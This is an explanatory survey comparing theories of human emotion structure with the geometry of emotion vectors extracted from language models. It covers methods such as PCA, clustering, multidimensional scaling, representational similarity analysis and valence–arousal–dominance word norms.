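# The geometry of emotion representations in language models, compared with theories of human emotion

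## What do theories of human emotion say an emotion space should look like?

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. It represents each word as a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Emotions such as joy, fear and guilt correspond to directions in that space, and researchers compare the arrangement of those directions with the arrangements that psychologists have proposed for people. To do this, they need to state the human theories in geometric terms, specifying which emotions should lie close together, which should lie opposite each other, and how many axes are needed to represent them all.

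An emotion space represents emotions as points, with more dissimilar emotions farther apart. Psychologists had already mapped colours this way. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods, describes how Roger Shepard recovered a colour circle using only people's judgements of how alike pairs of colours looked. The colour map has a physical basis in the three kinds of cone cell in the human retina. Nobody has found an equivalent for emotion, and proposed emotion spaces range from two to twenty-seven dimensions. Anger and fear are a useful pair for comparing the theories, which place them quite differently.

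### Axes of meaning

The oldest of these axes came from research on the meaning of words, not on emotion. In the 1950s, the American psychologist Charles Osgood used a method called the semantic differential, in which people rated all kinds of words on scales between opposites, such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. He then applied factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated ratings, and repeatedly found the same three: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Later studies found them again among speakers of many languages, and Osgood came to think that they were emotional in nature.

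Mehrabian and Russell reasoned that if people judge almost anything by evaluation, activity and potency, there should be three matching emotional responses, which they named pleasure, arousal and dominance. Most researchers now call pleasure "valence", meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Arousal is how activated or calm the emotion is. Mehrabian's later *Incorporating Emotions and Personality in Artificial Intelligence Software* describes it as physical activity together with mental alertness, so a chess player in deep concentration counts as aroused. Dominance is how much a person feels in control rather than controlled.

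In 1977 Russell and Mehrabian published evidence that people can reliably rate emotion words on valence, arousal and dominance. Dominance helps distinguish anger from fear. Both are unpleasant and high in arousal, so valence and arousal barely separate them, but an angry person typically feels some power over the situation and a frightened person does not. The theory therefore predicts three axes, roughly at right angles, with anger and fear close together on valence and arousal but far apart on dominance.

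Russell soon gave the third axis less weight. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) argued that dimensions beyond valence and arousal explain little of the variation in people's judgements, that researchers disagree about what they are, and that they describe the causes or consequences of an emotion more than the emotion itself. Earlier work by the psychologist James Averill gave some support to the point about disagreement. In a 1975 study of emotion terms, he had found two dimensions instead of the expected potency dimension, one for control and one for depth or importance. By the end of the century, the two-axis view was close to standard. Barrett and Russell (1999), in *The Structure of Current Affect*, stated flatly that there are two dimensions, citing self-reports of feeling, the meanings of emotion words in many cultures and ratings of facial expressions.

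### Russell's circle

In Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016), Russell recalled drawing schemas on a chalkboard as an undergraduate research assistant, looking for a simple way to organize hundreds of emotions. He said he arrived at a circle by intuition alone, with similar emotions side by side and opposite emotions across from each other.

That drawing became the circumplex, a model in which emotions are spread around a circle whose two axes are valence and arousal. An angle θ is enough to specify an emotion, with valence equal to cos θ and arousal to sin θ. This is a stronger claim than that emotions vary along two axes, which would also allow them to gather in four clumps at the ends of the axes or scatter anywhere on the plane. The similarity of two emotions, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, falls from 1 for identical emotions through 0 at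 a right angle to −1 for opposites. Russell set eight reference points at 45-degree intervals: pleasure at 0°, excitement at 45°, then arousal, distress, misery, depression, sleepiness and, at 315°, contentment.

Russell tested the model on 28 words, first using people's judgements about the words and then using reports of how people felt. In the first study, he asked 36 students to sort the words into the eight reference categories, then arrange the categories around a circle with opposite feelings opposite each other and similar ones close together. Ten of the 36 produced exactly the predicted order, and the median correlation between a student's layout and the prediction was 0.80. Russell then calculated an angle for each word from the sorting. *Happy* was at 7.8°, *excited* at 48.6°, *tense* at 92.8°, *miserable* at 188.7°, *sleepy* at 271.9° and *calm* at 316.2°. *Afraid* and *angry*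 were near each other in the quarter of the circle for unpleasant, activated states.

The second study tested whether a circle would appear without instructions to make one. Another 34 students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, sorted the 28 words into groups of similar states four times, using 4, 7, 10 and then 13 groups. Russell counted how often each pair of words was grouped together and applied multidimensional scaling to the counts, which places items on a map so that similar ones are close together. Its measure of misfit, called stress, was 0.288 with one dimension, 0.073 with two and 0.053 with three. Most of the improvement came from adding the second dimension, and the two-dimensional map was again roughly a ring.

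For the third map, Russell had the same words rated directly on valence and arousal, and the two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Any one of the three maps accounted for about 94 or 95 percent of the variation in any other. This is strong evidence about how English-speaking students organise these 28 words, but the choice of words is a weaker point. The list includes *sleepy*, *tired* and *droopy*, which many people would hesitate to call emotions, and without them the circle would have a wide gap at the bottom. A list of only clear-cut emotions could therefore give an arc or a horseshoe even if Russell were entirely right.

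Russell also pointed out that the circle can be described with different axes. Rotating the valence and arousal axes by 45 degrees gives one axis from depression to excitement and another from distress to contentment, and these describe the circle equally well. Finding a circle is therefore not quite the same as finding valence and arousal.

### Kinds, wheels and trees

Basic-emotion theory holds that a few emotions, such as anger and fear, are distinct biological kinds, each with its own facial expression and, in many versions, its own brain circuit. Paul Ekman, its best-known advocate, relied heavily on experiments in which people were given a short story about someone in an emotional situation and picked the matching face. His usual list has six emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise.

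Ekman measured recognition rather than distance, so the geometry has to be inferred from his theory. If anger is a separate kind of emotion, then irritation, rage and indignation should cluster together, with a clear gap between them and any form of fear. If all six kinds are also equally different from each other, the six points need five dimensions and vary equally along all five, so no pair of axes would dominate. Few basic-emotion theorists would insist on equal distances, since happiness differs from sadness in a way that disgust does not. But the more a space consists of two strong axes with a smooth spread of points, the less it resembles a set of separate kinds.

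Robert Plutchik's 1980 wheel arranges eight basic emotions in a circle as four opposed pairs: joy and sadness, trust and disgust, fear and anger, and surprise and anticipation. Each emotion varies in intensity, as when annoyance rises through anger to rage, and neighbouring emotions mix, so that joy and trust together make love. A few emotions can therefore combine into many, and Plutchik put the number of states that people can experience at 34,000. If the wheel is right, an emotion and its weaker forms should share a direction in the emotion space and differ in distance along it, and a blend should fall between the emotions that make it up.

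Plutchik's model appeared while Russell's paper was under review, and Russell described the two models as similar but not identical. They put anger and fear in opposite relationships. Plutchik arranged emotions by what they are for, and because attack is the reverse of flight, he placed anger and fear opposite each other on his wheel. Russell's students put them side by side when judging how emotion words resemble each other.

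In 1987, Phillip Shaver and colleagues also had people sort emotion words into piles, but they analyzed the results with hierarchical clustering, which joins the two most similar items, then the next most similar, until all the words form a single tree. The tree first divides into positive and negative emotions. Below that is what they called the basic level, which contains love, joy, anger, sadness, fear and perhaps surprise. The lowest level consists of small groups of near-synonyms. *Universal Development of Emotion Categories in Natural Language* (Hupka, Lenton and Hutchison, 1999) puts the number of these groups at 25. The basic level also has support from outside the sorting task, because it largely matches the emotions that people mention first when asked to name some, and those that children learn to name first.

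A perfect tree can be identified from the distances between emotions, because the two largest distances among any three emotions must be equal. For example, annoyance and rage sit on one branch and tenderness on another, so annoyance and rage should be equally far from tenderness. A circle often breaks this rule, because some members of a group are closer to the next group than others are.

The same data can appear to support either clusters or dimensions. Saito and Nakamura, in *Hierarchical structure of the categories of Japanese emotion*, had 167 undergraduates rate the similarity of 20 Japanese emotion words. Cluster analysis gave five groups (love, joy, sadness, anger and fear), much as in English. Multidimensional scaling of the same ratings gave two axes, positive to negative and weak to strong. Each method returns its own kind of structure whatever the data, so we need to compare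 how well the two results fit, but many papers report only one of them.

### Twenty-seven dimensions, or three

In *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner thought the older studies had used too few emotions and too few examples of each. They searched the internet for short videos matching 34 emotions from earlier lists and collected 2,185. Each of 853 Americans watched a small share of them. Some viewers marked which of the 34 emotion words described what they felt, some rated their feelings on 14 scales, including valence and arousal, and others chose freely from a list of 600 terms. Cowen and Keltner concluded that the videos reliably evoke 27 varieties of reported experience.

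Their statistical method, split-half canonical correlation analysis, divides the judgements of each video into two halves and looks for patterns in one half that recur in the other. Each pattern that recurs more than expected by chance counts as a dimension. The categories blended into one another, with anxiety shading through fear and horror into disgust, and calmness through the appreciation of beauty into awe. This theory therefore predicts a geometry with far more than two dimensions, each close to an everyday emotion word, with continuous paths between many of them.

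The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues objected that the method checks how well judgements match categories the researchers had fixed in advance, so it could not discover whether those categories exist. Cowen and Keltner (2018), in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, replied that the algorithm does not rely on predefined categories. They added that ordinary factor analysis looks for items that vary together, so it misses an emotion such as awe if reports of it do not vary with reports of other emotions. They also argued that the 34 categories captured most of the information in the 14 scales, while the scales missed much of the information in the categories. The reply is fair about the algorithm but weaker on the choice of material, because the 34 words guided the search for videos and limited the answers the main group could give, so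 the analysis could not have found more than 34 dimensions.

Their reply also separated two questions that the older debate had treated as one: how many dimensions an emotion space has, and whether emotions cluster or spread out along them. A space can have 27 dimensions without any clean clusters.

The number of dimensions depends partly on the rule for deciding which ones to keep. Yanting Han and Ralph Adolphs, who co-wrote the 2025 review, showed people the same videos, collected ratings on 28 continuous scales and found three dimensions: valence, arousal and one they named generalizability. Lin and colleagues trace much of the discrepancy to this rule. Han and Adolphs kept the dimensions that explained most of the variation in the ratings, whereas Cowen and Keltner kept every dimension that was statistically reliable, however little it explained. If awe reliably explains a small amount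 of variation, only Cowen and Keltner's rule would count it, so both results can be true of the same viewers.

### Judging the event

Appraisal theorists such as Richard Lazarus and Klaus Scherer hold that an emotion arises from how a person evaluates an event: whether it is new, whether it helps or hinders what the person wants, who caused it, and whether the person can do anything about it. Someone who finds a stranger in the kitchen may be afraid or furious, depending largely on whether they think they can do anything about it.

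On this view, the axes of an emotion space should track features of situations. Dominance, which Russell had set aside as being about causes and consequences, becomes a central axis, usually called power or control. In work that Lin and colleagues list, Johnny Fontaine and colleagues asked speakers of English, French and Indonesian to rate emotion words on 68 features and obtained four dimensions: valence, power, arousal and novelty, in that order. *Feeling Blue or Seeing Red?*, a study of emotion and colour, describes the Geneva Emotion Wheel, a questionnaire from the same research tradition. The wheel arranges 20 emotions in a circle around axes of valence and power, whereas Russell's circle uses valence and arousal.

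### Categories that people make

Constructionism is the view that people make emotions by categorising bodily feeling with concepts learned partly through language. Its leading proponent, Barrett, also co-authored the 1999 claim that two dimensions suffice. The two positions are compatible because valence and arousal describe a raw background feeling, which Barrett and Russell call core affect, and people use concepts to make a period of that feeling into anger, embarrassment or homesickness.

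Barrett, in *The Conceptual Act Theory*, treats an emotion such as anger as a category whose instances fit the situations in which they arise. A driver's anger and a mourner's anger need not share any facial movement, bodily change or brain pattern. Barrett (2017) borrows the idea from Darwin, who saw a species as a population of varied individuals and any description of it as at best a statistical summary that no individual had to match. *The theory of constructed emotion* (2016) criticizes neuroscience for searching the brain for categories inherited from folk psychology. The categories are still not random, and *Misconceptions about Psychological Construction Theories* (2015) objects that critics mistake "no shared essence" for "arbitrary grouping".

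The geometric prediction is looser than the others, which makes it harder to test. Instances of fear should scatter widely and overlap with instances of anger, and the centre of each cloud should be just an average, with no special status. The groupings should also shift with the context and with the language a person has learned.

The best evidence on language comes from *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019), which examined 2,474 spoken languages for colexification, the use of one word for two related concepts. English, for example, uses *funny* for both amusing and odd. If many languages use a single word for two emotions, their speakers presumably regard those emotions as similar. The networks of emotions linked by shared words differed considerably between language families, though families that were geographically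 closer had more similar networks. In every family, however, emotions were separated mainly by valence and physiological activation. Both findings fit constructionist theories, in which everyone shares two broad axes and people learn the finer arrangement. The variation is harder for basic emotion theorists to explain. They may reply that words are poor evidence about biology, and they can point to Hupka and colleagues, who found that languages add emotion categories in a fairly similar order, with anger and guilt among the first.

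### Concepts of emotion and emotions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people rating words, sorting words or matching words to pictures. It concerns emotion concepts, meaning what people know about emotions such as fear, rather than the emotional episodes themselves. A person can sort *afraid* next to *angry* while feeling neither. Lin and colleagues say that confusing concepts with emotions is very common. They think most studies measure an unknown mixture of the two, since someone who reads a sad story may report the feeling it caused or merely the feeling that seems appropriate. They also suspect that many of the theories explain different things: Ekman worked on facial signals, Russell mostly on the meanings of words, and Cowen and Keltner on what people say they felt during a video.

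In a fourth study, Russell tested the circle against feelings by having 343 students rate how well each of 518 adjectives described their own state that day. Two principal components, the directions along which a set of data varies most, accounted for 45.8 percent of the variation in the 28 words of interest, and the next three together added only 13.1 percent. The words again fell into a rough circle, though a less tidy one. The students' scores for pleasure and arousal correlated at 0.36, whereas the word ratings had shown almost no relation. Russell's explanation was that reports of feeling also reflect how often states occur. If people are delighted more often than tranquil, and bored more often than angry, pleasure and arousal will rise and fall together in daily life even though they are separate concepts.

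Russell nonetheless believed that the two structures are fundamentally the same, because people use their concepts to interpret their own states before they become aware of them. Others would be wary of that agreement. A few years earlier, the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade had argued that patterns in personality ratings mostly reflect how the rater thinks. A language model learns from text, so anything we learn from its geometry will be first of all about concepts.

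The table gives each theory's prediction, along with the place it assigns to anger and fear.

| Theory | Predicted shape | Anger and fear |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, arousal and dominance | Three axes, roughly at right angles | Close on two axes, apart on dominance |
| Russell's circumplex | Two dominant axes, with emotions in a ring | Neighbours |
| Basic-emotion theory | A few tight clusters with gaps between them | Separate clusters |
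| Plutchik's wheel | Four opposed pairs, with degrees of intensity and blends | Opposites |
| Shaver's hierarchy | A tree: positive or negative, then five or six families, then near-synonyms | Separate branches on the negative side |
| Cowen and Keltner's categories | Some 27 dimensions, with gradients between many of them | Separate dimensions, with fear shading into horror |
| Appraisal theory | Axes for features of the event, such as power and novelty | Apart on power |
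| Constructionism | Two broad axes, with finer groupings that vary by language and context | Overlapping, at no fixed distance |

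## How is an emotion space extracted from a language model and compared with human data?

Psychologists build an emotion space from what people say about emotion words or their own feelings. Researchers can read a language model's internal numbers directly, but none is labeled "fear", so they must choose which ones to use and how to average them.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed vector (a list of numbers) for each one in its embedding table. Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and each vector contains 4,608 numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, 46 in this model. Each layer revises the vector at every position in the text, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state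 at that layer.

Researchers take emotion vectors from hidden states because hidden states, unlike embeddings, carry information from the preceding words. The word *palms* has the same embedding in a story about a beach and a story about a job interview, but its hidden state differs, and in the second story it may carry information about nervousness. Researchers can also run the same procedure on the embedding table alone to check how much of the geometry comes from the choice of words.

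### The Anthropic recipe

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the usual reference point. The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They chose 171 emotion words, from *afraid* to *worthless*, and 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a student whose scholarship application fails. For each combination of emotion and topic, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories about a character feeling that emotion, 205,200 in total. They banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms in the prompt, so a story about nervousness had to rely on details such as damp palms, a bouncing leg and a voice that barely comes out. Without the ban, the vector for *nervous* might reflect little more than the word itself.

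The Anthropic team inspected 300 of the stories by hand but gave no pass rate. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) used the same Claude model to generate new stories to the same design, then ran them through Gemma 2 27B. In a hand-checked sample of 300 of the new stories, 298 clearly showed the intended emotion and none used the banned word. One of the two failures was a story for *perplexed* that showed guilt instead.

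The next step is to run the stories through the model being studied and average the hidden states. Write h(x, t) for the hidden state of token t in story x at a chosen layer, and T for the number of tokens in the story. The vector for one story is

s(x) = [h(x, 50) + h(x, 51) + … + h(x, T)] / (T − 49)

The average starts at the 50th token because the emotion should be apparent by then. Averaging s(x) over the 1,200 stories for emotion e gives m(e), and subtracting the mean over all 171 emotions gives the emotion vector:

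v(e) = m(e) − (1/171) Σ m(e′)

Every topic appears equally often under every emotion, so the subtraction removes most of the topics' effect on the averages, as well as features common to Claude's stories in general. It cannot remove details that appear mainly with one emotion. For example, if Claude's nervous characters nearly always have damp palms, the vector for *nervous* will partly represent damp palms.

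Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion could still influence the measurements, so they added a cleaning step. They had Claude generate unemotional dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, about programming or geography for example, and found the directions along which the hidden states for this text vary most. They kept enough of these directions, u₁ to uₖ, to account for half the variance, and removed them from each emotion vector:

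v′(e) = v(e) − Σⱼ (v(e) · uⱼ) uⱼ

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the results. In Hollowell's replication, this cleaning step removed 18 percent of the variance in the emotion vectors. Some of that variance could be real emotional information that happens to lie along the same directions, but Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings hold without the cleaning.

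Most analyses used a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. This gives 171 points in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the two strongest patterns among them resemble valence and arousal. Finding and interpreting such patterns requires further methods, each with its own limitations.

### Angles between emotions

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

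Here |a| is the length of a. The cosine is the same measure of similarity as on Russell's circle and runs from 1 to −1. It does not depend on length, so it cannot be used to test Plutchik's idea that annoyance and rage share a direction and differ in intensity. On that theory their cosine would be 1, the same as the cosine of an emotion with itself.

The sign of the cosine between two emotion vectors depends on what the researchers subtracted. The 171 vectors in the Anthropic recipe add up to zero, so some pairs must have negative cosines. A negative cosine is therefore not very surprising by itself, but it is informative that joy has one with sadness and not with, say, excitement.

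Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They took the hidden state of the last token of each comment in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled as neutral or with any of 27 emotions. They then computed each emotion's vector by subtracting the average hidden state for neutral comments from the average for that emotion. Every vector therefore includes whatever generally distinguishes emotional from neutral text. This raises all the cosines between vectors, so cosines from the two methods are not directly comparable.

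### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) avoids that problem, because it subtracts the mean of the emotion vectors before doing anything else. It then finds the direction along which the points vary most (PC1), the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance (PC2), and so on. Formally, these directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

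C = (1/n) Σ v(e) v(e)ᵀ

where n is the number of emotions and the v(e) have a mean of zero. Each component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

Suppose a model had only two dimensions and we measured four emotions: joy at (2, 1), calm at (2, −1), anger at (−2, 1) and sadness at (−2, −1). Both coordinates average zero. The mean square of the first coordinate is 4, the mean square of the second is 1, and the products of the two coordinates sum to zero, so the covariance matrix has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. PC1 lies along the first coordinate and accounts for 4/5, or 80 percent, of the variance. PC2 lies along the second and accounts for the other 20 percent. Joy and calm score 2 on PC1 while anger and sadness score −2, so we would call PC1 valence. Joy and anger score 1 on PC2 while calm and sadness score −1, so we would call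 PC2 arousal.

Those names are our interpretation, since PCA returns only directions and the percentage of variance each explains. The signs are also arbitrary, because (−1, 0) describes the same axis as (1, 0). Hollowell set the signs by choosing anchor emotions before making any comparison, so that *furious* and *ecstatic* would fall on the positive side of PC2 and *calm* and *serene* on the negative side.

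The result also depends on which emotions are on the list. If the four points were at (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2), both coordinates would have the same variance, and PCA could return the two diagonals just as well as valence and arousal. Russell's circle has the same ambiguity. With real data, adding or removing a few emotions can rotate two components within the plane they span if they explain nearly equal shares of the variance.

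These percentages are not a reliable measure of importance, so valence in the example does not necessarily matter four times as much as arousal. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to detect two features of its input, one simple and one complicated, and did so perfectly on new examples. The simple feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance just before the output and the complicated one for about 5 percent, although the network used both for the same kind of decision. The leading components showed clear clusters for the simple feature and almost no trace of the complicated one. An emotional distinction that accounts for little of the variance could likewise matter a good deal to what a model writes.

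### Groups

K-means sorts the points into k groups, where the researcher chooses k. It looks for the grouping that minimises the summed squared distance from each point to the centre of its group:

Σ |v(e) − c(e)|²

where c(e) is the centre of the group containing e. For the four emotions above and k = 2, grouping by valence gives a total of 4 and grouping by arousal gives 16, so k-means puts joy with calm and anger with sadness. With k = 3 it would split one of these pairs, for no good reason. The method always returns as many groups as the researcher requested, so ten groups are not evidence that there are ten kinds of emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues used k = 10, and Claude supplied the names of the groups, which can make them look more coherent than they are.

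A better test is whether the groups survive a rerun, since k-means starts from random centres and can settle on different answers. The adjusted Rand index measures the agreement between two groupings. It counts the pairs of emotions that both groupings treat alike, either together or apart, and corrects for chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (maximum agreement − expected agreement)

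Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Hollowell ran k-means on Gemma's vectors from 50 random starts, and the groupings from different runs scored an average of 0.686 against each other, with a minimum of 0.467. Tight cores such as anger stayed together while emotions like *infatuated* and *bored* changed groups, so it would be unwise to rely much on which group any one borderline emotion falls into.

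### Maps from distances

Multidimensional scaling (MDS), which Russell applied to his students' sorting, needs only a table of dissimilarities between items. The classical version squares the dissimilarities to get a matrix D², and then computes

B = −½ J D² J

where J is the matrix that subtracts row and column means. The leading eigenvectors of B, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, give the coordinates of the map. With ordinary straight-line distances this is PCA by another route, and the four emotions come back as the same rectangle, perhaps turned or flipped. MDS becomes more useful when the dissimilarities come from somewhere else, such as human judgements.

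Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, built their emotion space using supervised probes, which are simple models trained to predict a label from hidden states. For each pair of emotions in GoEmotions, they trained a probe to tell the two apart and used its accuracy on unseen comments as the distance. If the probe can barely separate annoyance from anger, the two are close. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so the distance has a maximum however different two emotions are. Choi and Weber also used only the comments that the language model had classified correctly, about 19 percent of them for Gemma 2 9B, so their map covers the clearer cases.

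If a distance measure has a ceiling, it understates large distances, and MDS can then draw a straight line as a curve. Suppose three emotions lie on a straight line, one unit apart, but the measure gives 1.5 for the distance between the two ends instead of 2. No straight line fits those numbers, so MDS draws a triangle. With many emotions, the same distortion produces a horseshoe, known in psychology as the Guttman effect. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) describes an "extraordinary" horseshoe in ecological data from Belgium, where the underlying gradient closely followed altitude. *Manifold learning* (2023), a review of mapping methods, warns that a horseshoe may be an artefact and a sign that the map has lost one of the data's dimensions.

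This matters for Russell's circle because an incomplete circle can look much like a bent line. Repeating the analysis with another distance measure helps, and Choi and Weber report that their main findings hold with cosine distance.

### Axes that emerge and axes that researchers fit

PCA uses no human ratings, so if PC2 correlates with arousal, then arousal is one of the main ways the emotion vectors differ. Researchers can instead start with the ratings and look for the direction that best reproduces them. This answers the easier question of whether a weighted sum can extract information about arousal from the vectors.

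Ridge regression is a common way to fit such an axis. Let z(e) be the position of emotion e on the first k principal components and y(e) its rating, with the average rating subtracted. The method chooses weights β that minimise

Σ [y(e) − z(e) · β]² + λ |β|²

The first term penalises errors, the second penalises large weights, and λ sets the balance between them. The fitted axis is the sum of the components, each multiplied by its weight.

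Arousal can look much more prominent in a model when it is measured with a fitted axis than with a single component. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sun and colleagues found that the best single component correlated at only 0.54 with arousal, while an axis fitted to several components reached 0.87. (The ratings were the model's own answers about each emotion word, though human ratings worked at least as well.) In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell got 0.67 from PC2 alone and 0.89 from a fitted combination. The fitted figures alone would suggest that arousal was nearly as prominent as valence.

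Fitting also inflates correlations substantially. After centring, 27 emotions span at most 26 dimensions, so an ordinary regression on 26 components could reproduce any 27 ratings perfectly, even random ones. With ten components, it would explain on average 10/26, or 38 percent, of the variation in random ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. The λ term reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it. A fitted axis is much more convincing when it predicts ratings for emotions left out of the fit.

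Some methods fall between these cases. If researchers search many components and layers for the best match with human arousal ratings, they are using the ratings to choose the axis, even though PCA did not use them to compute it. Choi and Weber compare their maps with human ratings by Procrustes alignment, which rotates and uniformly rescales one map to fit another as closely as possible. This leaves much less freedom than a regression on ten components, and a good fit is evidence about the map's overall shape. But a good fit cannot show that the map's own main axes are valence and arousal, because the rotation is chosen using the human ratings.

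### Comparing tables of similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without finding axes. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the method, which makes a table of dissimilarities between the same items for each system and then correlates the tables. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced it to neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models but could not say which neuron corresponded to which unit. Comparing a language model with human data poses the same problem, since nothing in a person's judgements corresponds to the 300th number in a hidden state.

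Suppose the human and model tables for three emotions look like this:

| Pair | Human dissimilarity | Human rank | Model dissimilarity | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy and calm | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Calm and anger | 0.8 | 2 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Joy and anger | 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 | 2 |

Both tables make joy and calm the closest pair, but they disagree about which pair is farthest apart. The differences in rank are 0, −1 and 1. With m pairs and rank differences d, Spearman's rank correlation is

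1 − 6 Σd² / [m(m² − 1)] = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5

An ordinary correlation of the same dissimilarities gives 0.95, because the swapped pairs have similar values in both tables. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) generally recommends rank correlations, since there is seldom a reason to expect a linear relationship between the two sets of distances. It recommends another rank measure, Kendall's τ_A, for theories that predict many equal distances, such as any version of basic-emotion theory in which all the basic emotions are equally far apart. The usual coefficients score such theories too highly.

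One strong distinction can dominate the comparison and make it misleading. If people and a model both separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions, their tables may correlate well even if they differ on everything within each half. Lampinen and colleagues show that, by RSA, a network that had learned both a simple and a complicated task looked very similar to one that had learned only the simple task and very different from one that had learned only the complicated task.

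The meaning of an RSA result also depends on which two tables the study compares. Sofroniew and colleagues used RSA to compare Claude's layers with one another, which tests whether the arrangement is stable through the model. They compared the model with people separately, by correlating the principal components with Russell and Mehrabian's 1977 ratings for the 45 emotions that appear on both lists.

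### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how often a match this good would arise by chance. Researchers shuffle the emotion names in one of the two data sets, recompute the correlation, and repeat this many times. The RSA example has only three emotions, so their names can be arranged in six ways, which give rank correlations of 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1. Half of these correlations are at least as high as the observed 0.5, so the example gives no evidence of a real match.

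The shuffling has to apply to emotions, not pairs. A list of 171 emotions gives 14,535 pairs, but these are far from independent because moving one emotion changes its distance to the other 170. Treating each pair as a separate observation would make weak results look very strong.

Hollowell shuffled the labels 5,000 times and never matched the observed correlation of 0.67 between Gemma's PC2 and human arousal, which rules out chance fairly conclusively. To estimate how uncertain the size of the correlation is, Hollowell used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 45 emotions at random from the original 45, allowing repeats, and recomputes the correlation each time. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.48 to 0.80, so with only 45 emotions, a difference of 0.1 between two models could easily be noise.

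## Can human ratings of valence, arousal and dominance be predicted from word vectors and model states?

Hollowell had human ratings for only 45 emotions. Psychologists have published far longer lists of ratings, called norms, which cover words such as *earthquake*, *librarian* and *siesta* as well as the names of emotions. Researchers label a model's axis "valence" or "arousal" because it correlates with norms like these, so any fault in the norms carries over to the label. With the longer lists, researchers can also test on thousands of words how well a computer estimates, from text alone, how pleasant, exciting or powerful people find each word.

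### The main norms

For more than a decade, most researchers relied on the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), which Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang published in 1999. Their participants rated 1,034 words on all three dimensions, using nine-point scales. Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, extended the method to most well-known English nouns, verbs and adjectives. They recruited 1,827 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants rated how they felt while reading each word, using lists of about 350 words with one scale per list. Most words received between 18 and 30 ratings per dimension. Average valence was 8.48 for *happiness* and 1.48 for *murder*, while average arousal ranged from 1.6 for *grain* to 7.79 for *insanity*.

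Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, used best–worst scaling for 20,007 words instead of rating scales, because people use rating scales inconsistently and tend to favour one part of the scale. In best–worst scaling, a person sees four words and picks the one with the most of a quality such as arousal and the one with the least. These two choices show the order of five of the six pairs. A word's score is the share of times people picked it as the most minus the share of times they picked it as the least, rescaled from 0 to 1. Each word appeared in eight sets of four, and at least six people judged each set, so each score is based on about 48 judgements.

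The current version, *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025), adds about 25,000 words and 10,000 common phrases, for a total of 55,001 entries. About eight people rated each new entry on an ordinary seven-point scale, so the lexicon now mixes scores from two methods.

Researchers usually measure agreement among raters with split-half reliability. They divide each word's raters into two random halves, compute a score from each half, and correlate the two sets of scores across words.

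| Norms | Entries | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warriner and colleagues | 13,915 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Mohammad, 2018 | 20,007 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mohammad, additions of 2025 | about 35,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Some of the improvement in the later, nearly perfect figures probably comes from the procedure. The 2025 instructions told raters to choose the answer that most English speakers would agree with, rather than to report how a word made them feel. Both of Mohammad's projects also dropped anyone who scored below 80 percent on check questions with answers fixed in advance, which removes careless raters and perhaps some raters who sincerely disagreed. People may agree closely about which words count as exciting but differ in how excited they feel, and Warriner's 0.69 is probably closer to a measure of agreement about feelings.

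### What the dominance ratings measure

The two sets of norms share all 13,915 of Warriner's words, so their scores can be compared directly. Mohammad found that the scores correlate at 0.81 for valence, 0.62 for arousal and only 0.33 for dominance. Each set is fairly consistent internally, so noise can't explain the low correlation for dominance. The two sets must be measuring partly different things under that name.

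In Warriner's ratings, dominance correlates with valence at 0.717: words that make people happier also make them feel more in control. This understates the overlap, since noise in either set of ratings pulls a correlation towards zero. The standard correction divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

0.717 / √(0.914 × 0.770) ≈ 0.85

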